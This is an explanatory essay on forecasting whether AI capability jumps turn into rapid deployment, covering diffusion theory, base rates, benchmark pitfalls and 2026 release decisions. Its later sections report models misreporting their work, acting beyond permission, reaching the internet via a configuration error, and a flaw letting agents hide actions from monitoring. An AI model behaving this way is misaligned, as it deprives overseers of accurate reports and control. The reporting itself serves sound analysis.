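# Forecasting whether an early AI capability jump will lead to rapid deployment

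## The question and the ideas it rests on

Forecasting deployment from a capability jump means judging, soon after an AI system does something no earlier system could, whether people and firms will use the new ability widely within a few years. A capability jump is a rise in what the best system can do that is large compared with earlier yearly progress on the same measure. Deployment is the whole process of bringing that capability into use, starting with release, the developer's decision about who may use the system. It continues through adoption (the share of potential users who use the technology at all) and intensity of use (how much of the relevant work they do with it), and ends with the effect on output. The deployment lag is the time from the first demonstration to a stated level of use.

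The lag between a demonstration and ordinary use has varied enormously, even within AI. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe that large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and produce it) made a translation application almost trivial to build, and that translators have already lost many jobs. Driverless cars, they note, took more than two decades to develop. Since either a short or a long lag can follow an impressive demonstration, a forecaster has to know what must happen between the demonstration and ordinary use to tell which is more likely.

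### From invention to diffusion

Researchers usually divide the development and spread of a technology into three stages, following the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, who wrote in the 1930s. *Time for a Change* (Grubler 1997) illustrates them with nuclear power. Invention is the first demonstration that something is feasible, such as Enrico Fermi's Chicago reactor, which sustained a controlled chain reaction in 1942. Innovation is the first usable product, such as the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania, which began generating commercial electricity in 1958, sixteen years later. Diffusion is the technology's spread among its potential users. By the late 1990s, more than a hundred reactors supplied about 20% of American electricity.

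For AI, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay treats a new method, such as the large language model, as the invention and a product that people can buy or open as the innovation. Narayanan's lecture slides on the same thesis, *AI as Normal Technology*, match each stage with a way to measure it: benchmarks for methods, "uplift" studies (which test how much a product helps people at their work) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the later reorganisation of work. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. News of a capability jump usually comes from a benchmark, so it concerns the first stage.

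Grubler writes that people ignore the overwhelming share of inventions. He cites an analysis of several hundred major innovations over two centuries, in which the step from invention to innovation typically took fifteen to forty years. Even a large inventive effort can fail to solve a problem. In nineteenth-century America, sparks from wood-burning locomotives set fire to towns and forests, and inventors registered more than a thousand patents on devices to catch the sparks. None of them solved the problem, which ended when railways replaced steam engines with diesel and electric ones.

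In AI this first link often fails because a system that does well in testing is unreliable outside it. The essay's best example is a tool from Epic, a supplier of hospital software, that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate when Epic validated it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors far too many false alarms. Its training data had included whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which physicians do because they suspect sepsis, so the tool had in effect been given the answer. Benchmarks can mislead even without such an error. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam emphasizes recall, which language models were already good at. Preparing a legal filing has no single correct answer and is much harder to score.

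The second link, from a working product to wide use, depends on many separate decisions. Hall (2004) points out in *Innovation and Diffusion* that buyers choose between adopting now and adopting later. The benefits are uncertain and arrive gradually over the life of the technology, while most of the costs come at the start and cannot be recovered. Even a firm that expects to gain may therefore do well to wait until it knows more. If many firms reason this way, diffusion is slow even though nobody has rejected the technology.

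The purchase price is often a small part of those costs. A technology usually needs complements, meaning other things that must change before it brings benefits, such as workflows, skills, data, infrastructure or law. Hall reports an estimate by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that the full cost of adopting information systems built on networked personal computers was about ten times the cost of the hardware. Free software has these other costs too. A developer can make a new AI product available to everyone with an internet connection on the day of release, but Narayanan and Kapoor stress that availability is not the same as use, and people still have to change their habits.

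Adoption also leads to better products. Users discover what is wrong with a product, its makers improve it, and the improved version suits people who had no use for the first one, so a poor first product is weak evidence about later versions. The old technology may improve too. Sailing ships became much more productive in the nineteenth century, under competition from steam.

Forecasters who seem to disagree about AI are sometimes forecasting different stages of its development and use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, separates the existence of a capability from its operational deployment and from the transformation of society. In the report's example, a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045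 could both be right. Language models largely drafted the report, and the researchers checked it.

### The shape of adoption

The number of people using a successful technology usually follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then accelerating, then levelling off. Hall gives the example of electric motors in American manufacturing, which supplied about 4% of the industry's horsepower in 1898. Their share climbed steadily until about 1940 and levelled off at around 90%, presumably because other motors were better suited to a few specialised uses.

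On such a curve, takeoff is the first large, sustained rise after the slow start, which came in about 1910 for electric motors. The inflection point is when growth is fastest and begins to slow, though in everyday speech it often means takeoff. The ceiling is the level at which adoption stops rising, which can be well below 100%.

Two different mechanisms produce the same S-curve. In the first, everyone knows about the technology, but some people stand to gain more from it than others. Those with the most to gain adopt it immediately, most others follow as the price falls or the product improves, and a few adopt it last. In the second, people stand to gain equally but learn of the technology from one another, so new adoptions accelerate until few people are left to tell. The difference matters for AI because almost everyone in rich countries has now heard of it. If ignorance was the obstacle,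 it has mostly gone, but AI is still more useful in some jobs than in others.

The S-curve describes technologies that last, whereas fads rise quickly and then collapse. Hall finds that fads are more common among practices, such as management methods, than among physical products, perhaps because a firm that has paid for a machine is reluctant to abandon it. A monthly subscription to an AI service is arguably closer to a practice than to a machine, so an early surge of subscribers is somewhat weaker evidence of lasting use than an equal surge in equipment sales.

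Some technologies also complicate the forecast by having many uses. Economists call electricity, the computer and the internet general-purpose technologies. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) applies the term to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) because people use it across a wide range of occupations and tasks. Adoption of a general-purpose technology is better pictured as several S-curves, one for each use, than as a single curve. Millions of people may use a chatbot to write emails while hardly anyone uses it to prepare a tax return. If the chatbot became much better at tax returns, its email users could easily try it for that because they already have the product open, but only some of them would adopt the new use.

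### Reference classes and base rates

Forecasters can use what happened to earlier capabilities to estimate what will happen to a new one. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to the present one to learn from. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. For example, if 5 of 20 comparable jumps were followed by wide use within five years (the numbers are invented), the base rate is 25%. A sensible forecast starts near that figure and changes with evidence about the particular case.

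Choosing the class is much harder than doing the arithmetic. In Hall's figures for American households, the clothes washer took more than 40 years to go from a quarter of households to three quarters, while the video recorder took less than 10. Someone forecasting the spread of a new home device in 1980 could have defended either "appliances" or "home entertainment" as the comparison, and the two would have given very different answers. Forecasters usually deal with this by trying several classes and seeing how much the answers differ.

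The other danger is selection bias. The span of fifteen to forty years that Grubler cites comes from *major innovations*, all of which eventually reached the market, so it leaves out the inventions that were ignored. A base rate drawn from technologies that people still remember will be too high, because people remember them in large part because they succeeded. A forecast made on the day of a jump should use a reference class of cases that looked equally promising on their own first day, including the ones that came to nothing.

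### A question with a definite answer

The question "Will AI soon transform the law?" is so vague that two people could disagree about the answer. A forecaster can score a prediction only if it specifies the capability, the potential users, the level of use that counts, and the deadline. For example, a forecaster could estimate the probability that, by the end of 2029, at least 20% of practising lawyers in the United States will say in a nationally representative survey that they used an AI system to draft a court filing in the previous week. At the deadline, the answer will be yes or no. Over many such questions, events that a good forecaster gives a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten.

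The level of use deserves the most care, because the answer depends on how use is measured. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), a St. Louis Fed blog post by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports several measures from their August 2024 survey. Of Americans aged 18 to 64, 39.4% used generative AI. Among those with jobs, 28.1% used it for work, and 10.6% had done so every day of the previous week. It assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. If the threshold were 20%, the answer would be yes on the first two measures and no on the last two.

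However, making a question more precise can make it less relevant. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay criticizes the forecasting site Metaculus for a question on "human-machine intelligence parity" that depended on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040, but the essay argues that so diluted a definition means little for AI's effects on work. The criticism is fair, and it is a reason to ask about use rather than test scores. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later companion piece, calls the social impact of AI in three to five years "anyone's guess", even if capabilities stand still. But social impact includes surprises such as the popularity of AI companions. The share of lawyers who use a given tool is a much narrower quantity, and there are past cases to compare it with.

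Here, "rapid" deployment means that about 20% of potential users have adopted the capability within three to five years of the jump. One argument for this convention is that it roughly matches the pace of technologies that most people regard as fast. The St. Louis Fed post puts adoption of the personal computer at 20% three years after the IBM PC of 1981, and adoption of the internet at about the same level two years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995. Generative AI had nearly twice that after about two years. The gap is smaller at work, where the NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* reports 28% adoption after two years, against 25% after three for the PC.

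The other is mathematical. Hall notes that growth on a logistic curve, the most common formula for an S-curve, accelerates most at about 20% adoption. That is 20% of those who will ever adopt, so if only half of potential users ever do, the acceleration peaks at 10% of potential users. A technology that has passed 20% is usually past its slow start.

The convention is stricter than it looks because it measures time from the capability jump, whereas the comparisons with the PC and the internet measure it from the first mass-market product, which may come years later. For nuclear power, the deadline would have passed eleven years before the first commercial plant opened. The convention is lenient in one respect, because a person who uses the tool once a month counts as much as one who relies on it all day.

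### Who needs the forecast

A firm that expects AI to be widely used sooner than it is spends money it cannot recover on software, retraining and reorganisation, perhaps for a product that a better one will soon replace. If it expects wide use too late, it misses the gains and starts learning to use the technology after its competitors already know how. Investors face a similar choice on a larger scale, since they may tie up capital in capacity that is not yet in demand or miss the chance to own assets that are.

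People make career decisions based on such forecasts. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would read scans better than doctors within five years. Narayanan contrasts this with projections that radiology will grow for decades, and adds that the growth does not seem to depend on any identified skill at which radiologists still outperform AI. Hinton based advice about deployment on a forecast about capability. A medical school that followed his advice would have turned away students whom hospitals later needed.

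Governments have to act before they know whether a capability jump will lead to rapid deployment. Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that waits for mass displacement will leave workers unprotected in the meantime. Acting on a false alarm also does harm, because premature rules discourage research and burden small firms more than large ones. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody can count the projects that never began.

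AI safety researchers often need to act before a model is widely used. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if few biologists ever use it. But other harms, such as dependence on an unreliable system, grow with the number of users, so researchers still need to forecast how quickly deployment will happen. If they expect it too late, they won't have tests or safeguards ready when the users arrive. Expecting it too early can lead them to move scarce staff away from problems that current systems already cause.

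## What counts as a capability jump

New AI models usually set a record on some benchmark. A record alone is weak evidence of a jump, because the best score on most benchmarks rises several times a year. Before calling a rise a jump, a forecaster has to know how fast the measure was already rising.

### Counting in years of progress

The research group behind AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, measures jumps in years. The size of a jump (its word is "discontinuity") is the number of years by which a new result came early, judged by the earlier trend:

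size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the last value

In the group's example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years, but they took only five, so the invention came 95 years early. If a measure grows by a percentage rather than a fixed amount, the same calculation can be done with doublings. Suppose computers had been doubling in speed every two years, and a new one is eight times as fast as the best of a year ago. That is three doublings, or six years of progress in one year, so the jump is five years.

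AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years the progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that actually passed. It counts a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything longer as large. If a measure stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once, the jump is zero. A result also needs at least two earlier data points to establish a trend.

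How large a jump appears depends on the trend it is measured against. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the SS Great Eastern, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it. Measured against linear or exponential growth in ship size, it came about 400 years early. But the warships that Grace used for comparison had been growing faster than exponentially, and on a curve that fits them better, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. AI Impacts therefore calls a jump "robust" only when a researcher judged it a clear departure from a well-established trend.

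### How often jumps happen

The group did 21 case studies covering 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives. It found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of them large. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust, among them the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the atomic bomb. How the ten inventions were used afterwards is a separate matter, and some had little use.

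Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained a large robust jump. This share is at best an upper limit for technology in general, because AI Impacts found trends by asking readers and friends for examples of abrupt progress, offering a bounty for them, and searching for images of abrupt graphs. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that 20 of 1,000 trends contain a large jump. If people suggest 15 of those 20 and 25 of the others, then 15 of the 40 suggestions, nearly 38%, will contain one, although the true rate is 2%. The upper limit is only approximate, because the group studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

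Researchers disagree about how often jumps happen, even within AI Impacts. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) gives an "extremely low base rate for all technologies". Two years later, with more cases to draw on, Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". One outside forecaster avoided the selection problem by taking fifty technologies from a general Wikipedia list. He judged that twelve of them, or 24%, had a big jump at some point, and guessed that about one in ten would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. However, he relied on his own reading of encyclopedia articles rather than on data. Critics also objected that some of his jumps, such as petroleum, were in how much people used a technology, not in how well they could do the task it was for.

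The two counts agree better when converted to yearly rates. A third or a tenth of technologies may jump at some point in a history of decades or centuries, but both methods give a single trend a roughly 0.1% chance of jumping each year, or about one in two hundred over five years. AI has hundreds of benchmarks. If 300 of them behaved like independent trends, there would be a large jump on one of them about every three years. They aren't quite independent, since the same models drive them all. A jump on some benchmark picked out afterwards is therefore much less surprising than a jump on a benchmark that a forecaster named in advance.

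The kind of measure matters too, as the counts in AI Impacts' main page show.

| What the measure tracks | Example | Trends | Jumps over 10 years | Of these, over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of a product | Size of ships | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| A technical quantity | Intensity of light | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job | Cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Everything else | Books produced | 8 | 5 | 4 |

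Six trends are too few to prove much, but the pattern makes sense because engineers can push a single feature to an extreme by sacrificing others. The first transatlantic telegraph cut the time to send a short message from more than a week to a few hours, which put it two thousand years ahead of the trend. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for a text of more than about 1,400 words.

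Sometimes a jump appears because steady progress reaches a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further every year since 1903, but none could set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until its range reached about 1,600 miles. By the time one could, in 1919, planes were already about four times as fast as the best liners, so the record jumped. Anyone who had followed the range of aircraft could have predicted this. AI may be similar, since a model that improves slightly each month is no use for a particular job until it is good enough.

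A jump can also be the start of faster progress. The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace offers this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress in the next few years than in the years before it.

Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a ten-year jump. The best chess programs improved so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a result four or five years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of a trend that was only two years old.

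### A benchmark that leapt and an index that did not

The obvious candidate for a capability jump in 2026 is the rise in AI scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by trial and error. People with no training can solve every game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the best AI model scored 0.37% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called the model "a meaningful step change" in a comment that OpenAI published with the launch.

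The rise came in several steps, however. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists successive scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in late July. When 7.8% was the record, Alberto wrote that anyone who extended the trend would expect models to master the benchmark by the end of the year.

AI Impacts' formula gives a similar result. Between March and late July, the best score rose by about 7 points a month. Six weeks later, Astra added 32.5 points, a little over four months' worth of progress, so it came about three months early. If we assume the score was growing by a constant percentage instead, Astra was slightly late, because the best score had grown about eighty-fold in four months and then only doubled in six weeks. The history is too short for either estimate to be reliable, and AI Impacts would be unlikely to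 call the departure from the trend robust.

The scoring also exaggerates the rise. According to The Decoder, a model's score on each level is the number of actions a good human player needed divided by the number the model needed, and then squared. Halving the number of actions therefore quadruples the score. If the human took 10 actions, a model that takes 40 gets 6%, and one that takes 20 gets 25%. The benchmark's designers also chose games that current models could not play, so the score had to start near zero and could only rise.

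Over the same months, a broader measure rose at about its usual pace. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its September 2026 figures, the highest score rose from 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 167 (GPT-6 Astra). The trend since late 2024 had been about 14 points a year, which would have brought the score to about 165, so after thirteen months it was less than two months ahead of the trend.

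A forecaster should call the ARC-AGI-3 result a jump in one ability, learning the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it, rather than a jump in AI generally. A forecast about other work, such as drafting contracts, should start from the index, which gives no reason to expect a sudden change. The ARC-AGI-3 result is more relevant if the work depends on exploring an unfamiliar system, such as a firm's old software. Yet a smooth index can't rule out rapid deployment, because gradual progress can still cross a threshold, as it did with aircraft. Some critics think the distinction between smooth and abrupt progress is irrelevant because progress that looks gradual to the specialists who track it can still surprise everyone else.

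Entirely new abilities are also hard to measure as jumps. When a system first does something, the measure goes from zero to a positive number, so the formula gives an infinite jump. AI Impacts excludes such cases, giving the example of a scooter brand whose numbers went from none to one on the first day of production. A broader measure on which there was already some progress avoids this problem. For example, if no AI could file a tax return last year and one can today, its cost and accuracy can be compared with those of accountants and existing software. An important new ability should sharply improve the broader measure too, so one that doesn't is probably minor.

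### When the harness does the work

Astra has a second score from the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories so that the model can still use them.

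The difference between harnesses was larger than the effect of letting the model think harder. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter run that scored 99.9% also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the Standard run that scored 62.7%.

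Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which had made the same comparison, explains that the two scores come from different tests, because Sol's was measured on the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that Sol did far better when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives that result as 38.3%. The fair comparisons are therefore 7.8% with 62.7% on the Standard harness, and roughly 38% with 99.9%. Both gains are large, but smaller than the thirteenfold increase the headlines implied.

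A harness can produce real gains. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, accepts general settings that every customer can switch on, but rules out software written to beat the benchmark. Such software doesn't carry over to other tasks. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which researchers had written a special harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. General settings help ordinary users. For a forecaster, they mean that part of an apparent jump was available before the new model came out, and that further gains may already be possible with software nobody has written yet.

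The gap persisted through the end of the year. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These figures need care because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from either harness, and which model ranks first depends on the harness. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led in the Standard harness with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 scored 70.3%.

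### When the benchmark is at fault

A score can also rise because the test questions were in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, was long the usual measure of how well AI writes code. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit which found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

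Leaked answers raise the score, while faulty tests lower it. The faulty tests affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the set, so a system that wrote only correct code but had no other clue to what the tests required might stall at around 84%. A score above that could well reflect memorized answers rather than skill. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. A forecaster who had treated the last few points gained on it as progress in software engineering would have been mistaken.

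Developers can also train a model on the style of a benchmark without seeing its questions, which is harder to detect. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. ARC Prize attributed the model's 30.2% score on that benchmark to better reasoning. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. The gain on ARC-AGI-3 probably reflects both better reasoning and skill specific to that type of game, but the evidence doesn't show how much of each.

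### Once is not the same as every time

People also confuse what a model can do with what it does dependably. Narayanan and Kapoor call this difference the "capability-reliability gap" and regard it as a major barrier to useful AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' commentary on their essay, quotes the term.

Figures from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, show how wide the gap is. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time a person needs. The model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates. In late 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model released earlier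 the same month, the estimates were 2 hours 42 minutes and 32 minutes. The newer model looked like a large advance at 50% but was no better at 80%. The estimates are also very uncertain, and METR's range for Claude's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to more than twenty.

The 80% horizon is a better guide to use than the 50% horizon because someone has to deal with the failures. Suppose a worker gives a task to a model, checks the result, and redoes the task if the result is wrong. If checking takes 30% as long as doing the task, a model that succeeds half the time saves 20% of the worker's time, and one that succeeds 80% of the time saves 50%. If checking takes half as long as the task, the first model saves nothing and the second still saves 30%. The share of time saved is the success rate minus the share of the task's time that checking takes, provided the check catches every error.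 Where nobody checks, even 80% is far too low for most purposes. Extrapolating METR's curve for Opus 4.5 gives 90% success only for tasks of about seven minutes.

Reliability matters less where checking an answer takes almost no effort. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can run a model four times and keep whichever answer passes. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of the four will succeed 94% of the time. This is one reason to expect software firms to get value from a new ability earlier than hospitals or law firms.

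The gap also seems to close with time. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. The two horizons of Opus 4.5 were about 3.4 doublings apart, so at that pace, about fourteen months after a model can do a task half the time, its successors can do it 80% of the time. METR cannot say how large the gap is for the newest models, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and a model had reached that level by May.

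### Checking a reported jump

To check whether a jump is real, a forecaster should first get the old and new scores from the same harness and the same version of the questions, then compare the new score with the best earlier result by anyone, not just the same company's previous model. The forecaster should then look for a private test of the same ability that the developer could not have prepared for. It also helps to wait a few weeks to see whether competitors match the result. Google's and Anthropic's models passed 97% on ARC-AGI-3 within about ten weeks of Astra, so the result did not depend on anything unique to OpenAI, though by then every company had had months to train on the format.

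To judge whether a jump matters for work, a forecaster needs different evidence, starting with cost. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $18 for each game they solved. Astra's run cost $19,000 and covered at most 110 games, since 25 of the benchmark's 135 games are public. That is at least $170 per game, roughly ten times as much as a person. AI prices tend to fall, so the high cost is a reason to expect deployment to be delayed rather than to fail. The forecaster also needs the success rate on repeated attempts and an estimate of how long a person would take to check each answer.

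The most useful evidence would be a test on real work. ARC Prize warns that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which uses tasks from dozens of occupations, would come much closer to real work, but EconoTimes (2026) notes that the company gave no GDPval result for Astra. Until someone publishes a comparable result, the ARC-AGI-3 score should change a forecast about office work only a little.

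## Release decisions after a jump

However capable a new model is, nobody outside the developer can use it until the developer gives them access. Under internal use, only the developer's staff and the software agents they run have access. Restricted access adds customers the developer has selected. General availability lets anyone who signs up or pays use the model, though the developer may still cap usage or block certain functions.

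Forecasters must specify which level of access they mean by "deployment", because access can differ between capabilities of the same model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it promised paying ChatGPT customers access within days but kept the model's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. An August prediction that Astra would be "deployed" by October would have been right for office work but wrong for writing exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws).

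### A model for selected organisations

Anthropic had already restricted access to a model earlier in the year. METR tested an early version of that model, Claude Mythos Preview, in March. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a personal blog post, reports that Anthropic widened access to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries in June. A blog post is a weaker source than a company document, but if this one is right, the public still could not use the model at least two months after METR tested it.

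A restriction like this limits adoption whatever the demand, since 150 organisations cannot be a fifth of the firms in any large economy. People sometimes bypass such restrictions, but a few intruders don't amount to wide use. According to the same post, a group on Discord, a chat service, found the model by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

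OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the safeguards a model needs based on its measured capabilities. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and that the company was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

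OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, explains how the company assessed the model's ability to exploit software flaws. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had met some of those flaws in training. It therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws and had experts try the model on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both, broke out of the browser's sandbox and gained full control of the operating system.

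OpenAI released Astra two days later. Because the model had reached the Critical level, the company had to strengthen its safeguards before release. It trained Astra to resist attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, and in the company's tests Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop a task while it is running.

It is unclear exactly how long all this delayed the release. OpenAI says only that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release over "several weeks", and 27 days passed between the first public warning and the launch. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also gives a cause of disruption unrelated to Astra's abilities. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Astra was not involved, but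 OpenAI still paused some of its training for two weeks. A forecaster who followed only Astra's test results would have missed this second cause.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model in stages, starting with selected organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access, with ChatGPT subscribers and developers to follow. In large firms, an administrator had to switch Astra on. The general version would review code and patch flaws but refused to write even a trial exploit to prove that a flaw was real. OpenAI said it planned to offer less restrictive safeguards through its Daybreak programme "in the coming weeks".

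By November the default restrictions were tighter. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards. According to the card, OpenAI planned at launch to relax the refusals only for a small group approved for Daybreak Red, its programme for authorised attacks. Access to a withheld function can therefore shrink even as the model improves and becomes more widely available.

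### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The reason this time was the model's behaviour rather than a capability threshold. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was less reliable than its predecessor at explaining what it had actually done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that could be unsafe.

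The model had improved at finishing difficult tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to balance pushing through obstacles against staying within permitted limits. Customers want an agent that doesn't give up, so a jump in that ability makes the product more attractive, but it can also make the developer less willing to sell it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, 50 days after the company confirmed the cancellation and between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned October launch. The new model had similar faults. In OpenAI's tests it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and early versions were easier to trick into breaking the rules, which OpenAI partly corrected. A bad safety test result is therefore evidence that a release will be delayed, but the developer decides which results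 are bad enough to delay it, and outsiders can't easily predict that decision.

### How much the delays matter

OpenAI paused work again in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. This pause covered internal use of the most capable models as well as training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that both resumed on 1 October.

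| What OpenAI held back | Main reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Some training, including some of Astra's | Hugging Face incident | Two weeks |
| A large training run for later versions of Astra | Security of the training environment | Until 28 August |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | Possible Critical cyber capability | 27 days from warning to release |
| Training and internal use of the most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days |
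| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Honesty and staying within limits | Permanently; a successor came 50 days later |

These delays are short compared with the three to five years allowed for "rapid" deployment. A fifty-day delay is less than 5% of three years, so it hardly matters to a forecast with a 2029 deadline, but it could determine whether deployment happens within the next quarter. The permanent restrictions on particular functions matter much more to long-range forecasts.

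Later delays could be longer. OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that crosses its Critical threshold in biology, and safeguards for such a model may be harder to design. Containment problems also persist. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

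### Heavy use inside the developer

A model can do a great deal of work before any customer sees it. Other OpenAI models played a significant role in supervising the training of GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company said was a first. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that a model such as Astra must pass before staff can use it, and a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, the company's programming tool. Before widening internal use of Astra, OpenAI built a central system called Control Room that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

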